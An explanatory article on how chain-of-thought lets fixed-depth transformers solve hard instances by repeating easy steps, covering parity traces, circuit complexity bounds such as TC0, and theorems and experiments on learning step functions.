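# Chain-of-thought as a way to solve hard instances by repeating easy steps

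## How a hard instance becomes many easy steps

In chain-of-thought, a language model, which is a program that continues text, writes intermediate results before its final answer. To add 29 and 57, a model can print 86 at once, or it can first write that 9 and 7 make 16, put down the 6, carry the 1, and go on to the next column. The text between the question and the answer is the *trace*, also called a chain of thought or a scratchpad. An answer with no trace is a *direct prediction*. According to *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), models do best when they write such steps first.

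One explanation for the gain is that harder problems within a task need more steps, but each step stays easy. In the task of addition, each pair of numbers is an *instance*, and long numbers need more steps than short ones. The *step count*, k, is the number of steps an instance needs, and it serves here as the measure of hardness. No single step of a hundred-digit addition is harder than a step of a two-digit one. So a model that learned the step on short instances, where correct answers are easy to obtain, could in principle solve long instances by repeating it. Whether trained models do this is less settled. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the evidence on longer instances as mixed.

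### How a language model produces text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters such as digits. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Most current language models are *transformers*, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of *layers*, and each layer revises the list of numbers for every token in the text. In *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, Lee and Trott describe two steps in each layer. An attention step copies relevant information from one token's list to another's, and a feed-forward step then processes each list by itself. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

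One trip through the stack is a *pass*. The 2017 transformer had six layers in each of its two halves, and the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96. *Fixed depth* means that the designers choose the number of layers once and it does not grow with the question. A longer question gives the layers more tokens to process in parallel but no more operations in sequence, which a calculation needs when each result depends on the one before.

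Each pass produces one token, so a model needs many passes to write an answer. After each pass, it appends the new token to the text and runs the longer text through the same layers to get the next one. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, compare this to completing a film script whose last part is torn off. A machine that predicts one word at a time can finish the dialogue if someone keeps feeding the growing script back in. The model stops when it produces a special end token (*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, 2026). A trace of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 passes, and later passes can build on what earlier ones wrote. The limit on successive operations applies to each token, not to the whole trace.

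Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, write this loop as a function f that takes all the text so far and returns one token. Applying f T times, appending its output each time, gives a trace of T tokens, the last of which is the answer. They stress that f stays the same at every token, so a learner has only one function to find however long the trace is. Their theorems partly support this. For a class of functions with two possible tokens and a given VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class is, the number of examples needed grows at most with the logarithm of T if training shows the full traces. If training shows only questions and answers, it can grow in proportion to T. Both results assume the same T in training and testing, so neither covers generalization to longer instances.

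### The step function and the parity of 1101

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, give the repetition an exact form. Let Q be the question. The *state* s(i) is the intermediate result after step i, such as a running total or a carry digit. The *step function* g is the rule that turns the question and the current state into the next state:

s(1) = g(Q, nothing)

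s(i+1) = g(Q, s(i))

The answer is then read off s(k). Every step applies the same rule g, which uses only the question and the latest state. The state also determines when to stop. One application of g may take several tokens to write, so the number of steps k usually differs from the number of tokens in the trace.

Parity is the standard small example. The task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, describe the obvious sequential solution, which is to go through the bits from left to right and record the parity of the bits so far. For the string 1101 it runs like this:

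| Step | Bit | Parity before | Parity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 (no bits yet) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The trace is 1, 0, 0, 1. Its last entry is the answer: the string has three 1s, an odd number.

The rule at work keeps the parity when the bit is 0 and flips it when the bit is 1. Written out in full it is a table of four entries, one for each combination of parity and bit:

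| Parity before | Bit | Parity after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A table for direct prediction would need an entry for every string, or about a million entries at 20 bits and about a trillion at 40. The step table has four entries at any length, and a string as short as 1010 uses all of them. Some strings miss an entry, such as 1101, which never combines parity 1 with bit 0.

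The four entries don't cover finding the right bit. A model can't tell from a running parity of 0 whether the third bit or the thirtieth comes next. Under the strict definition, the state must also include the position, for example "third bit, parity 0". A model that sees its whole trace can instead work out the position from the number of parities it has written so far. Either way, a model could have the table right and still fail by applying it to the wrong bit.

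There is more than one way to break the same task into steps. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) give a trace for 1101 that reads even, odd, even, odd. Their program alternates the two marks until it has written one more mark than the string has 1s, and the last mark is the answer. The number of steps depends on the number of 1s, not the number of bits, and each step has to compare counts over the whole text.

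Parity illustrates the mechanism well, but it does not prove that a trace is necessary. Kraus and colleagues note that parity lies in TC0, the class of problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, and that TC0 is an upper limit on what a standard transformer can compute in one pass. Predicting parity directly is hard to learn, however. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied a version in which only some of the bits count and the learner must discover which. They proved that gradient-based training, which adjusts a network little by little, needs a great many updates when the training data contains only answers. When training also supplied the correct intermediate parities, their one-layer transformer could learn the task in a single update.

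### Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting

Researchers trained networks to repeat a learned step before they had models write the steps out. The network in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) contains a block of layers that can run any number of times, and its state is stored as internal numbers rather than text. After training on running parities of 32-bit strings, such networks got more than 90% of longer strings right when the block ran for more iterations.

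Later in 2021, a group based mostly at Google trained transformers to write their state as text. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) argued that because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it cannot spend more computation on a harder problem if it must answer in one pass. They left the architecture unchanged and added intermediate steps to the training examples, in a space they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records a carry of 0, then the digit 6 with a carry of 1, then the digits 86 with a carry of 0, and finally the answer. For computer programs, it lists each executed line and the values of the variables after it. On 200 small synthetic Python programs, a model trained this way predicted 41.5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 20% for direct prediction.

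Nye and colleagues also expected writing out intermediate results to limit the build-up of small errors. A network's internal numbers can drift a little each time they pass from one step to the next. Writing each result in digits removes that drift because a digit has no in-between values, but the network still carries any wrong digit into later steps.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write traces without extra training by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one example, Roger starts with 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution includes the steps 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On single-step problems the gain was very small or negative, as one would expect if traces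 help by splitting up long calculations. They also tested parity in everyday words. A coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others do not, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. The worked examples had two people, and some of the test questions had three or four.

As a control, they also had the model write a row of dots, as long as the equation for the problem, before it answered. It did about as well as when it answered directly. Extra tokens alone did not help these models, so the content of the steps must have mattered.

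Some writers still distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a scratchpad as a working memory whose entries are reused in later steps, and a chain of thought as a sequence of values with no explicit management. The distinction matters little for the argument about repeated steps, as long as the model can read the state it needs for the next step from the text.

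### What repeated steps offer to supervision

This particularly interests people who train and check AI systems, because they can label short instances reliably and can often check a single step where they could not check a long answer. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, describe the general aim as limiting human supervision to easy tasks while the model learns to do hard ones. They trained on solutions to problems from the three easier levels of a competition mathematics set and included the two harder levels in the tests. A second model, trained on the easy problems to judge solutions step by step, helped to pick out correct solutions to the hard ones. For research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider either training on easier tasks and relying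 on generalization, or splitting the hard task into parts that people can supervise. They warn that nobody can directly measure performance on the hard task, and that parts that are each sound can still combine into an overconfident whole when their uncertainties are correlated. Parity avoids this second problem because its answer is simply the last state, but there is no such simple rule for combining the parts of a judgement about whether an AI system is safe.

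### Seven conditions

A hard instance reduces to many easy steps only if all of the following hold.

1. A decomposition exists. There is a step function g, and a state that the model can write down, such that k repetitions lead from the question to the right answer.
2. The step function fits in one pass of a network of fixed depth. If a step is itself too deep for the layers, it needs a further division into smaller steps.
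3. Training on short instances selects g and not another rule that agrees with it there. Anil and colleagues found signs that models trained to predict parity directly were counting the 1s in the whole string, a method that broke down on counts outside the training range.
4. The model writes the state correctly, carries it forward and reads it back correctly, along with the right part of the question. Kraus and colleagues single out repeated copying and finding the most recent value of something as the two main obstacles to handling longer traces.
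5. The error per step is small relative to k. If errors are independent, a *step accuracy* of 99% gives a flawless run of 100 steps only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% the figure is about 90%.
6. Hard instances meet only states on which the model learned g. Running parity has two values and short strings show both, but a running total can grow past every total in the training data.
7. The process runs long enough and stops in time. The model has to write more steps than any training example had, and then produce the end token at the right point. On a graph-search task, Abbe and colleagues trained a model on traces of 6 steps, and it failed on instances that needed 12.

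Xiao and Liu (2024) prove part of this in *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason*. They show that a learner can handle instances of any length if the step function has finitely many possible inputs, the solution applies it recursively, and the trace format leaves no ambiguity about which elements the next step should use. Training must also cover all the possible inputs. They prove that if it omits some, there is always a function that fits every training example and is wrong on every omitted input. If 1101 is the only training string, two different tables fit the data perfectly but disagree when a 0 arrives while the parity is 1. Their guarantee for instances of any length assumes that the step is learned without any error, so it does not cover condition 5.

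A proof that a transformer can carry out a procedure shows that suitable internal settings exist, which bears on condition 2, but it leaves open whether training on short traces would find them. Earlier work had proved that transformers with traces can in principle imitate any computer program. Kraus and colleagues show that, under an idealized model of training with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking token positions, traces extend reliably to longer instances only for problems within TC0, the same limit that applies to a single pass. They recover the ability to imitate any program by letting the vocabulary grow with the problem and by changing what the trace records.

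## What a fixed-depth network cannot compute in one pass

Under condition 2, a step has to fit in one pass of a network whose number of layers does not grow with the instance. Theorists work out what fits by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, an older model of computation in which depth has an exact meaning. The comparison gives a limit on what one pass can compute, and it leads to a proof that a transformer can exceed this limit by writing tokens.

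### Circuits and depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns a string of input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its one input. A circuit's *size* is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so depth counts the operations that must happen in sequence, much as the number of layers does in a transformer.

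Each circuit takes inputs of one length, n, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each n. Complexity theorists group problems by how these circuits grow:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Its AND and OR gates take any number of inputs.
- TC0 has the same limits on depth and size but adds majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
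- NC1 allows only two inputs per gate, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps polynomial in n, even if no step can start before the previous one ends.

If one simple rule generates the circuits for all lengths, each class contains the one before it.

A shallow circuit can do some calculations that look sequential. People add long numbers from right to left because each column may need a carry from the column to its right. But a carry reaches a column exactly when some column further right produces one and every column in between passes it on. A circuit can check all these cases at once, so addition is in AC0.

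Researchers proved in the 1980s that fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. Adding majority gates makes it possible. For the string 1101, four gates built from majority can test in parallel whether it has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and at least four. The answers are yes, yes, yes and no, so the count is three, and a few more layers of gates determine that this is odd. A longer string needs more gates but no more depth.

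### The ceiling on one pass

A transformer layer multiplies, divides and adds numbers. TC0 circuits can do all of this, including adding n numbers at once, and stacking a constant number of them keeps the depth constant. Merrill and Sabharwal, among others, used this to prove that a fixed-depth transformer can compute in one pass only what TC0 circuits can, when each number has about log n bits.

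Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that these proofs add all the terms exactly and round once at the end, whereas computers round after every addition. They proved new limits that account for this repeated rounding. The TC0 ceiling still holds if the number of bits grows with log n and the decimal point stays in a fixed place, but it drops to AC0 if the number of bits is constant.

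Constant precision limits how high a network can count in a single pass. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, runs on a 16-bit number format that has no values between 256 and 258, so a running count that reaches 256 stays there because 257 rounds back to 256. With constant precision, a single pass cannot compute the parity of long strings, and the proof relies on no unproved assumption.

These statements describe what happens as n grows while the number of layers stays fixed. A model with 100 layers may well manage an instance that needs 50 successive operations. More layers would allow more operations, but the largest models have not become much deeper. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September 2026 that the depth of computation in the company's most advanced models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). He was responding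 to a controversy over reports that OpenAI was testing "recurrent depth", in which a model runs the same layers repeatedly. If the number of repeats grew with n, the limit on successive operations would no longer apply, but a fixed number of repeats would only raise it to a larger constant.

### Problems believed to lie above the ceiling

Addition and parity are both in TC0. The standard candidate for a problem outside TC0 is tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Each rearrangement is a permutation, written as a list of five places. Applying (2,1,3,4,5) and (2,3,1,5,4) in one order gives (3,2,1,5,4), and in the other order gives (1,3,2,5,4). Because the order matters, a network cannot simply count how often each permutation occurs, as it could when adding numbers.

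TC0 circuits can compute products of permutations of four or fewer objects, even when order matters, because these permutations break down into stages of modular counting. This breakdown fails for five objects. In a theorem published in 1986, David Barrington showed that shallow circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into a product of permutations of five objects. If TC0 circuits could compute such products, they could solve everything in NC1.

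Complexity theorists widely believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, still treat the difference as a conjecture. Lance Fortnow describes the general difficulty for the better-known question of P versus NP in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof that P and NP differ would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible set of weights in a neural network. A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would likewise have to rule out every shallow threshold circuit.

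The claim that one pass cannot track five objects depends on an unproved conjecture, and trusted conjectures in this field sometimes turn out to be wrong. The exponential-time hypothesis, from 1999, proposed a lower limit on the time needed to solve a standard logic problem, and researchers derived many other hardness results from it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the hypothesis is false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. The transformer results do not depend on that hypothesis. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a long-sought separation for circuits that add and multiply, but the five-object claim still depends on an unproved conjecture. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

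### One written token for each gate

Li and colleagues show how a transformer can use a chain of thought to compute what it cannot compute in one pass. Their transformer evaluates a circuit one gate at a time and writes each gate's output as a token. For each position, they store the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs in the *position encoding*, the numbers that mark a token's place in the text. In each pass, attention fetches the input values, the feed-forward step applies the gate, and the model writes the result.

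Their example is a circuit with two inputs and two gates. It outputs 1 if the first input is 0 and the second is 1. On the input 01 it runs like this:

| Current position | Next gate, from the encoding | Values fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | NOT of token 1 | 0 | 1, as token 3 |
| 3 | AND of tokens 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1, as token 4 |

The last token is the answer. The same method would work for a chain of a million gates, because each pass computes at most one gate. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero, because a value that took many successive operations to compute becomes an ordinary input token once the model has written it down. In general, a trace of T tokens is enough to imitate any circuit of size T.

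This also explains why models did no better when Wei and colleagues had them write dots in place of reasoning. A row of dots gives the model extra passes, but the dots are the same whatever the earlier passes computed, so later passes can't get a result from them.

One gate per token underestimates what a pass can do. In the construction, the list of numbers for each token grows only with log n. Li and colleagues prove that if the lists may grow polynomially with n and the precision with log n, networks that write T tokens can compute the same functions as circuits of about T + 1 parts, where each part can be any TC0 circuit. This makes condition 2 precise, since a step fits in one pass if it lies in TC0, at least for a network that is wide enough and has the right weights.

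### What longer traces add

Li and colleagues conclude that a transformer that writes only logarithmically many tokens before answering has the same upper bound, whether AC0 or TC0, as one that writes none. If a trace consists of 10 tokens, each 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible traces. A circuit can try all of them in parallel, keep the one in which every token follows correctly from those before it, and output its answer. The number of possible traces doubles with every token, so it stays polynomial as long as the length grows only with log n, and the whole search keeps constant depth.

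A transformer can recognize every regular language if its chain of thought has a number of tokens proportional to the input length n. A language is a set of strings, and it is regular if a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize it by reading one symbol at a time. Parity needs two states, and products of permutations of five objects need 120, one for each arrangement. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer can solve the permutation problem with a chain of thought of this length but not in a single pass.

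With a trace of polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve every problem in P. Li and colleagues get a somewhat larger class, P/poly, because they allow a separate network for each input length. Other groups reached similar results under different assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that problems outside P cannot have traces of polynomial length, according to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers with traces can solve a P-complete problem, one that every other problem in P can be translated into. According to Li and colleagues, that proof keeps the lists of numbers at a fixed size and lets the precision grow with log n, while their own fixes the precision and lets the lists grow with log n.

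Amiri and colleagues note that if a Turing machine, the textbook model of a step-by-step computer, solves a problem in some number of steps, a trace of proportional length is enough for a transformer to solve it. This construction gives a sufficient number of tokens, but the number needed can be much lower. For example, a Turing machine has to read all n bits of a string to decide whether they are all 1, but a transformer can decide this in one pass with a single attention head that detects any 0.

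### How short a trace can be

Writing tokens takes time and money, so it matters whether a shorter trace could do the same job. Amiri and colleagues prove that for parity, the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of bits. Their proof covers *hard attention*, a simplified model in which each attention head attends only to the position with the highest score.

Each head reads only one bit, but the whole input determines which one, so a single head can check a long string for a 0. The proof therefore needs more than the fact that parity depends on every bit. It fixes a small share of the input bits, chosen so that heads read these bits whenever the others could have affected which bit they read. Every internal value then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits. Fixing those bits too, for each token of the trace, determines the whole trace and with it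 the answer. If the trace is much shorter than the string, many bits are still free, yet the answer no longer depends on them. That is impossible for parity, because flipping any free bit changes the answer.

The same argument shows that, under hard attention, regular languages in AC0 need no trace and all others need one of at least linear length. Amiri and colleagues also prove linear lower bounds on trace length for multiplication, finding a median, and reachability, the question of whether a path connects two points in a graph.

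Unlike the claims about TC0, these bounds rest on no conjecture, but they apply only to transformers with hard attention. Real transformers use soft attention, which averages over many positions and can therefore count. Altabaa and colleagues found that this difference matters in practice. Their small trained transformers learned to decide whether most bits in a string are 1, even for longer strings than they had seen. Theories based on hard attention class this task, called majority, as too hard for one pass.

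Experiments on parity still agree with the bound. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and shortened the trace by leaving out some of the running parities. The models succeeded when the trace kept at least about one parity in three. When more were left out, the model had to combine more bits before writing the next value. A row of dots helped much less than real parities, even when it was far longer than the input. Two reasoning models of the time, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote traces that grew at least linearly with the length of the string.

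### Four tasks with and without a trace

Li and colleagues tested their theory on four tasks, one that lies in TC0 and three that probably don't.

In *modular addition*, the model adds a list of numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 7 or by 2 (the latter is parity), and the trace lists the running remainders. This is the one task within TC0. In *permutation composition*, the model combines a series of permutations of five objects, and the trace lists the arrangement after each one.

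*Iterated squaring* starts from a number r and repeatedly squares it, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p. With r = 2 and p = 11, the trace is 4, 5, 3, 9. Cryptographers conjecture that, for suitable numbers, parallel computation cannot speed this up much. Li and colleagues used primes below 1,000, which do not meet the exact conditions of that conjecture. In the *circuit value problem*, the model must compute the output of a random circuit. The trace lists each gate's type, input values and output in order. The problem is P-complete, so a TC0 solution would put all of P inside TC0.

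Transformers were trained on each task in three ways. Some learned from questions and answers only, others learned to write out the trace of intermediate results, and a third group was trained with *hints* as a control. The control is needed because a model that learns from traces is trained on many more correct labels than one that learns from answers, and the labels alone might explain why it does better. A model trained with hints also learns to predict the correct intermediate results, but it predicts them at the positions of the question and never receives them as input. It gets the information from the trace without the extra sequential computation.

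The transformers represented each token with 512 numbers and varied in depth. Li and colleagues trained each one for up to a million updates on batches of 64 new examples. For models with a trace, they counted an instance as solved only if the model predicted every token of the correct trace. This standard is strict because a model can occasionally reach the right answer after a mistake.

On modular addition, shallow models with hints did well at moderate lengths, but chain-of-thought traces gave a clear advantage on long inputs. On permutation composition, only models with a trace did well. Without one, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers. With a trace, a single layer could express iterated squaring. On all three serial tasks, traces beat hints and hints beat answers alone, with the widest gap in shallow networks. Models with a trace needed only a few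 layers, while those without one either needed many or failed at every depth tested.

The hints are the most informative part of the experiment because they make it unlikely that richer labels explain the whole gain. The dependence on depth is also what one would expect if shallow networks cannot perform enough operations in sequence. But a network's failure after training does not show that no suitable weights exist, since the optimizer may have missed them. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model for each input length, so their results do not show whether a model that learned the steps on short inputs could keep applying them on longer ones.

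### What can exist and what training finds

Many tasks that trained transformers cannot do in one pass lie within TC0, so this ceiling explains only some of their failures. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on 19 tasks, using inputs of up to 256 symbols and up to 65,536 examples. Two of the tasks, both versions of reachability, lie above TC0 if the usual conjectures hold, and the networks failed on both, as expected. The other 17 lie within TC0, but the networks learned only 8 of them.

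Pretrained language models did worse. Altabaa and colleagues tested five of them with reasoning switched off on 17 of the tasks, 15 of which lie within TC0. At 128 symbols, the models solved only two of those 15. They failed at parity and binary addition, though both have shallow circuits. These failures do not contradict the theorems, which only set an upper limit on what a network can compute in one pass. They do mean that a trace often helps with tasks for which the theorems do not require one.

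Parity shows that a network can fail to learn a function it has the capacity to compute. The four-layer networks could not fit even their training examples, which Altabaa and colleagues take as a sign that training got stuck, not that the architecture lacks the capacity. Li and colleagues report that one layer was enough for parity at the lengths they tried. They used up to 64 million examples, and in the hint setting they also supplied the running parities.

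Proofs that a trace can solve a problem also leave open whether a network would learn the solution, since they specify the weights by hand. Li and colleagues' construction would be especially odd for a network to learn because it stores the whole circuit in the position encodings. It also allows a different network for every input length, so a network built for 20-bit inputs has no instructions for handling a 21st bit.

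## Learning a single step from examples

Training starts from random weights and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error on the examples. This works only if some small part of the input helps at least slightly to predict the answer, since otherwise no small change reduces the error. In many tasks, no small part of the question helps predict the final answer, but some small part of the text written so far always helps predict the next step.

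### The globality degree

Abbe and colleagues measure this with the *globality degree* of a task, the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs in the input, carry some information about the answer. These tokens must be in the same positions for every instance. The information may shrink as the input length n grows, but no faster than a fixed power such as 1/n or 1/n², so information that halves with every extra input token does not count.

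The definition includes the token counts because a transformer can easily get them by averaging over all tokens, ignoring their order. The counts alone determine the parity of a whole string. The task becomes hard when only k of the n bits matter, with k at most n/2, and the learner does not know which. Seeing k − 1 of the relevant bits still leaves even odds of guessing the answer, because the last one can flip it, and counts over the whole string barely help. The globality degree is therefore k.

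With a trace, Abbe and colleagues apply the measure to each written token, counting earlier trace tokens as available inputs, and take the largest result. Suppose bits 2, 3, 5 and 8 matter and have the values 1, 1, 1 and 0. The running parities are then 1, 0, 1 and 1. The last one depends on only two tokens, the previous running parity and bit 8. The degree is 2, however large k is.

Kim and Suzuki proved that this version of parity is hard to learn from answers alone. A small transformer learned the parity of the first 200 of 400 bits when its training data included the running parities.

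The measure is less reliable for the parity of a whole string. This parity has the lowest possible degree, so Abbe and colleagues expect that some ordinary transformer can learn it directly. Amiri and colleagues point out that their own theory gives less reason to expect this. In the experiments described earlier, some small transformers learned the parity and others did not.

### The cycle task

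Many reasoning problems are solved by following links, as when "a implies b" and "b implies c" together give "a implies c". Abbe and colleagues first tested this on random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 arrows, asking whether a path led from one vertex to another. A transformer that answered directly was right about 80% of the time, but it mostly followed a shortcut, answering "no" only when the starting vertex had no outgoing arrow or the target had no incoming one. That rule alone is right about 82% of the time. On graphs made of cycles, where every vertex has one arrow in and one out, the model did no better than chance.

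They designed the *cycle task* to rule out such shortcuts. Each instance has 2n vertices. In half of the instances, the arrows form two separate cycles of n vertices, and the question names one vertex from each. In the other half, they form a single cycle of 2n vertices, and the question names two vertices that are n arrows apart. The model receives the list of arrows and must say whether a path connects the two vertices. Here is an instance with n = 3:

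a→d, b→e, c→a, f→b, e→f, d→c. Is there a path from a to f?

The answer is no, because a, d and c form one cycle and b, e and f form the other.

Any n − 1 arrows look the same in both kinds of instance, because they are too few to close a cycle of n vertices or complete a path between the two named vertices. The token counts are also the same in both, since every vertex has the same number of arrows. The globality degree is therefore at least n.

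A depth-first search gives a trace for this task by following the arrows from the starting vertex until it reaches either the target or the start again. In the example, the trace is a, d, c, a, followed by "no". Abbe and colleagues show that the trace has degree 3, because the current vertex in the trace and the two ends of the first arrow in the list give information about the next vertex. That arrow starts at the current vertex with probability about 1/(2n), and when it does, its other end is the next vertex. This probability shrinks only as a power of n, so it is large enough to count as information.

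This example also shows that the measure requires little, since a model that could use only the first arrow would almost always fail. Abbe and colleagues say the measure is mainly useful for traces when a slight advantage at a step leads to learning the step properly, which their definition does not guarantee.

The researchers trained GPT-2-style transformers with about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on the cycle task, with 512 new examples per update, and counted the updates needed to reach 95% accuracy. For direct prediction, the number of updates rose roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model failed at n = 7 and above, even after 100,000 updates and about 51 million examples. A transformer trained on depth-first-search traces learned the task easily as n grew. These results are for test paths as long as the training paths. The model trained on depth-first-search traces failed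 on longer ones.

Training on easier instances also helped, even without traces. When the training data mixed cycle tasks of every size from 2 to 7, the small model learned the sizes in order of difficulty and began to learn size 7 within 30,000 updates. Abbe and colleagues explain that easy instances lower the globality degree of the mixture, because a few arrows are enough to solve some of them. Training with traces was still much more efficient.

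### Traces with and without supervised steps

The depth-first-search model learned from correct traces. A model could instead write any text before its answer and receive feedback only on the answer. Abbe and colleagues call this an *agnostic scratchpad* and argue that it does not make tasks with high globality learnable.

They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as n grows, and that this remains true with an agnostic scratchpad. They prove only that learning fails on one variant of the cycle task.

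The variant has 3n vertices in n groups of three. Arrows lead from each group to the next, and from the last group back to the first. Each set of three arrows amounts to a rearrangement of three objects. The model must tell whether the vertices form three cycles or one. They form three if all the rearrangements together put every object back in its place, and one otherwise.

The proof uses the random initialization of the network's position encodings, which does not distinguish one group from another. This makes learning the task exactly as hard as learning a version in which some neighbouring rearrangements are swapped. The answers to these versions are almost uncorrelated, so a weight change that helps with one is useless for nearly all the others. Training on the correct labels therefore moves the weights almost exactly as training on random labels would. The difference shrinks exponentially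 with n, and polynomially many updates cannot make up for it.

The same argument applies to an agnostic scratchpad of any polynomial length, if training averages the loss over all the traces the model might write. Products of rearrangements of three objects can be computed in TC0, so the limit on what one pass can compute does not explain this failure.

The theorem assumes a network in which every token of the question can attend to every other. Language models normally let a token attend only to earlier ones, and Amiri and colleagues describe extending the proof to such models as an open problem. The experiments did restrict attention to earlier tokens. For supervised traces, Abbe and colleagues provide experiments but no general theorem, although Kim and Suzuki's proof covers parity.

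Another limitation is that every instance in the theorem is hard, since the answer always depends on all n rearrangements. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, show that easier instances can change the result. They studied a simplified one-layer transformer on a task of following arrows through a graph, rewarding it only for correct final answers and never showing it the intermediate steps. They prove that if enough of the training instances need only a few steps, the model learns to write the path vertex by vertex and can then follow longer chains. As the share of such instances goes to zero, learning becomes infeasible.

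Supervising the steps can also help a model that will later answer without writing them. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) solve a parity problem by combining the relevant bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one remains. For eight bits, this gives four intermediate parities, then two, then the answer. Training starts with all six intermediate parities shown, then hides the four, and then the two as well. Each stage trains one more layer to compute what is no longer in the text. The final network has three layers and answers in a single pass.

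They prove that for k bits this takes log₂ k stages and a number of examples polynomial in the input length. Their transformer is simplified, with an attention pattern that already separates the levels of the calculation. Even so, the result distinguishes two benefits of a trace, extra computation and easier training. A single pass was always enough to compute the answer, so the written steps were needed only for training to find the right weights.

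### One rule, many training examples

How many examples a learner needs is a separate question from whether gradient descent can find the rule. Because Joshi and colleagues apply the same function at every token, each position in a trace supplies another example of it. The parity trace for 1101 supplies four:

| Text so far | Correct next token |
|---|---|
| 1101 | 1 |
| 1101, then 1 | 0 |
| 1101, then 1, 0 | 0 |
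| 1101, then 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

A set of m traces, each T tokens long, gives mT examples. These examples are not independent, and the learner also has to get more tokens right, since one wrong token can make the answer wrong. Joshi and colleagues work out how these effects balance.

They count how many different ways the candidate functions can behave on the training data. The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly with the logarithm of this count. If the functions choose between two tokens and have VC dimension d, they can behave in at most about (eN/d)^d ways on N pieces of text, where e is about 2.72. With m questions and visible traces of T tokens each, N is mT, and the logarithm includes a term of about d log T. With answers only, the learner has to consider up to 2^T possible traces for each question, so N is about m × 2^T, and the term becomes d × T. For a trace of 1,000 tokens,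 d is multiplied by about 10 with visible traces and by 1,000 without.

The larger figure is a worst case. If there are only finitely many candidate functions, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of their number, regardless of how long the trace is or whether it is visible. This applies to any network of fixed size with limited-precision weights, although the bound is enormous for a large language model.

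The benefit depends on using the same rule at every step. If each position had its own rule, the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to T, even with visible traces. Joshi and colleagues compare this to a computer program, which can be short and still run for a long time. They construct a class of functions that can imitate any program, and the number of examples needed depends on the program's length and hardly at all on its running time.

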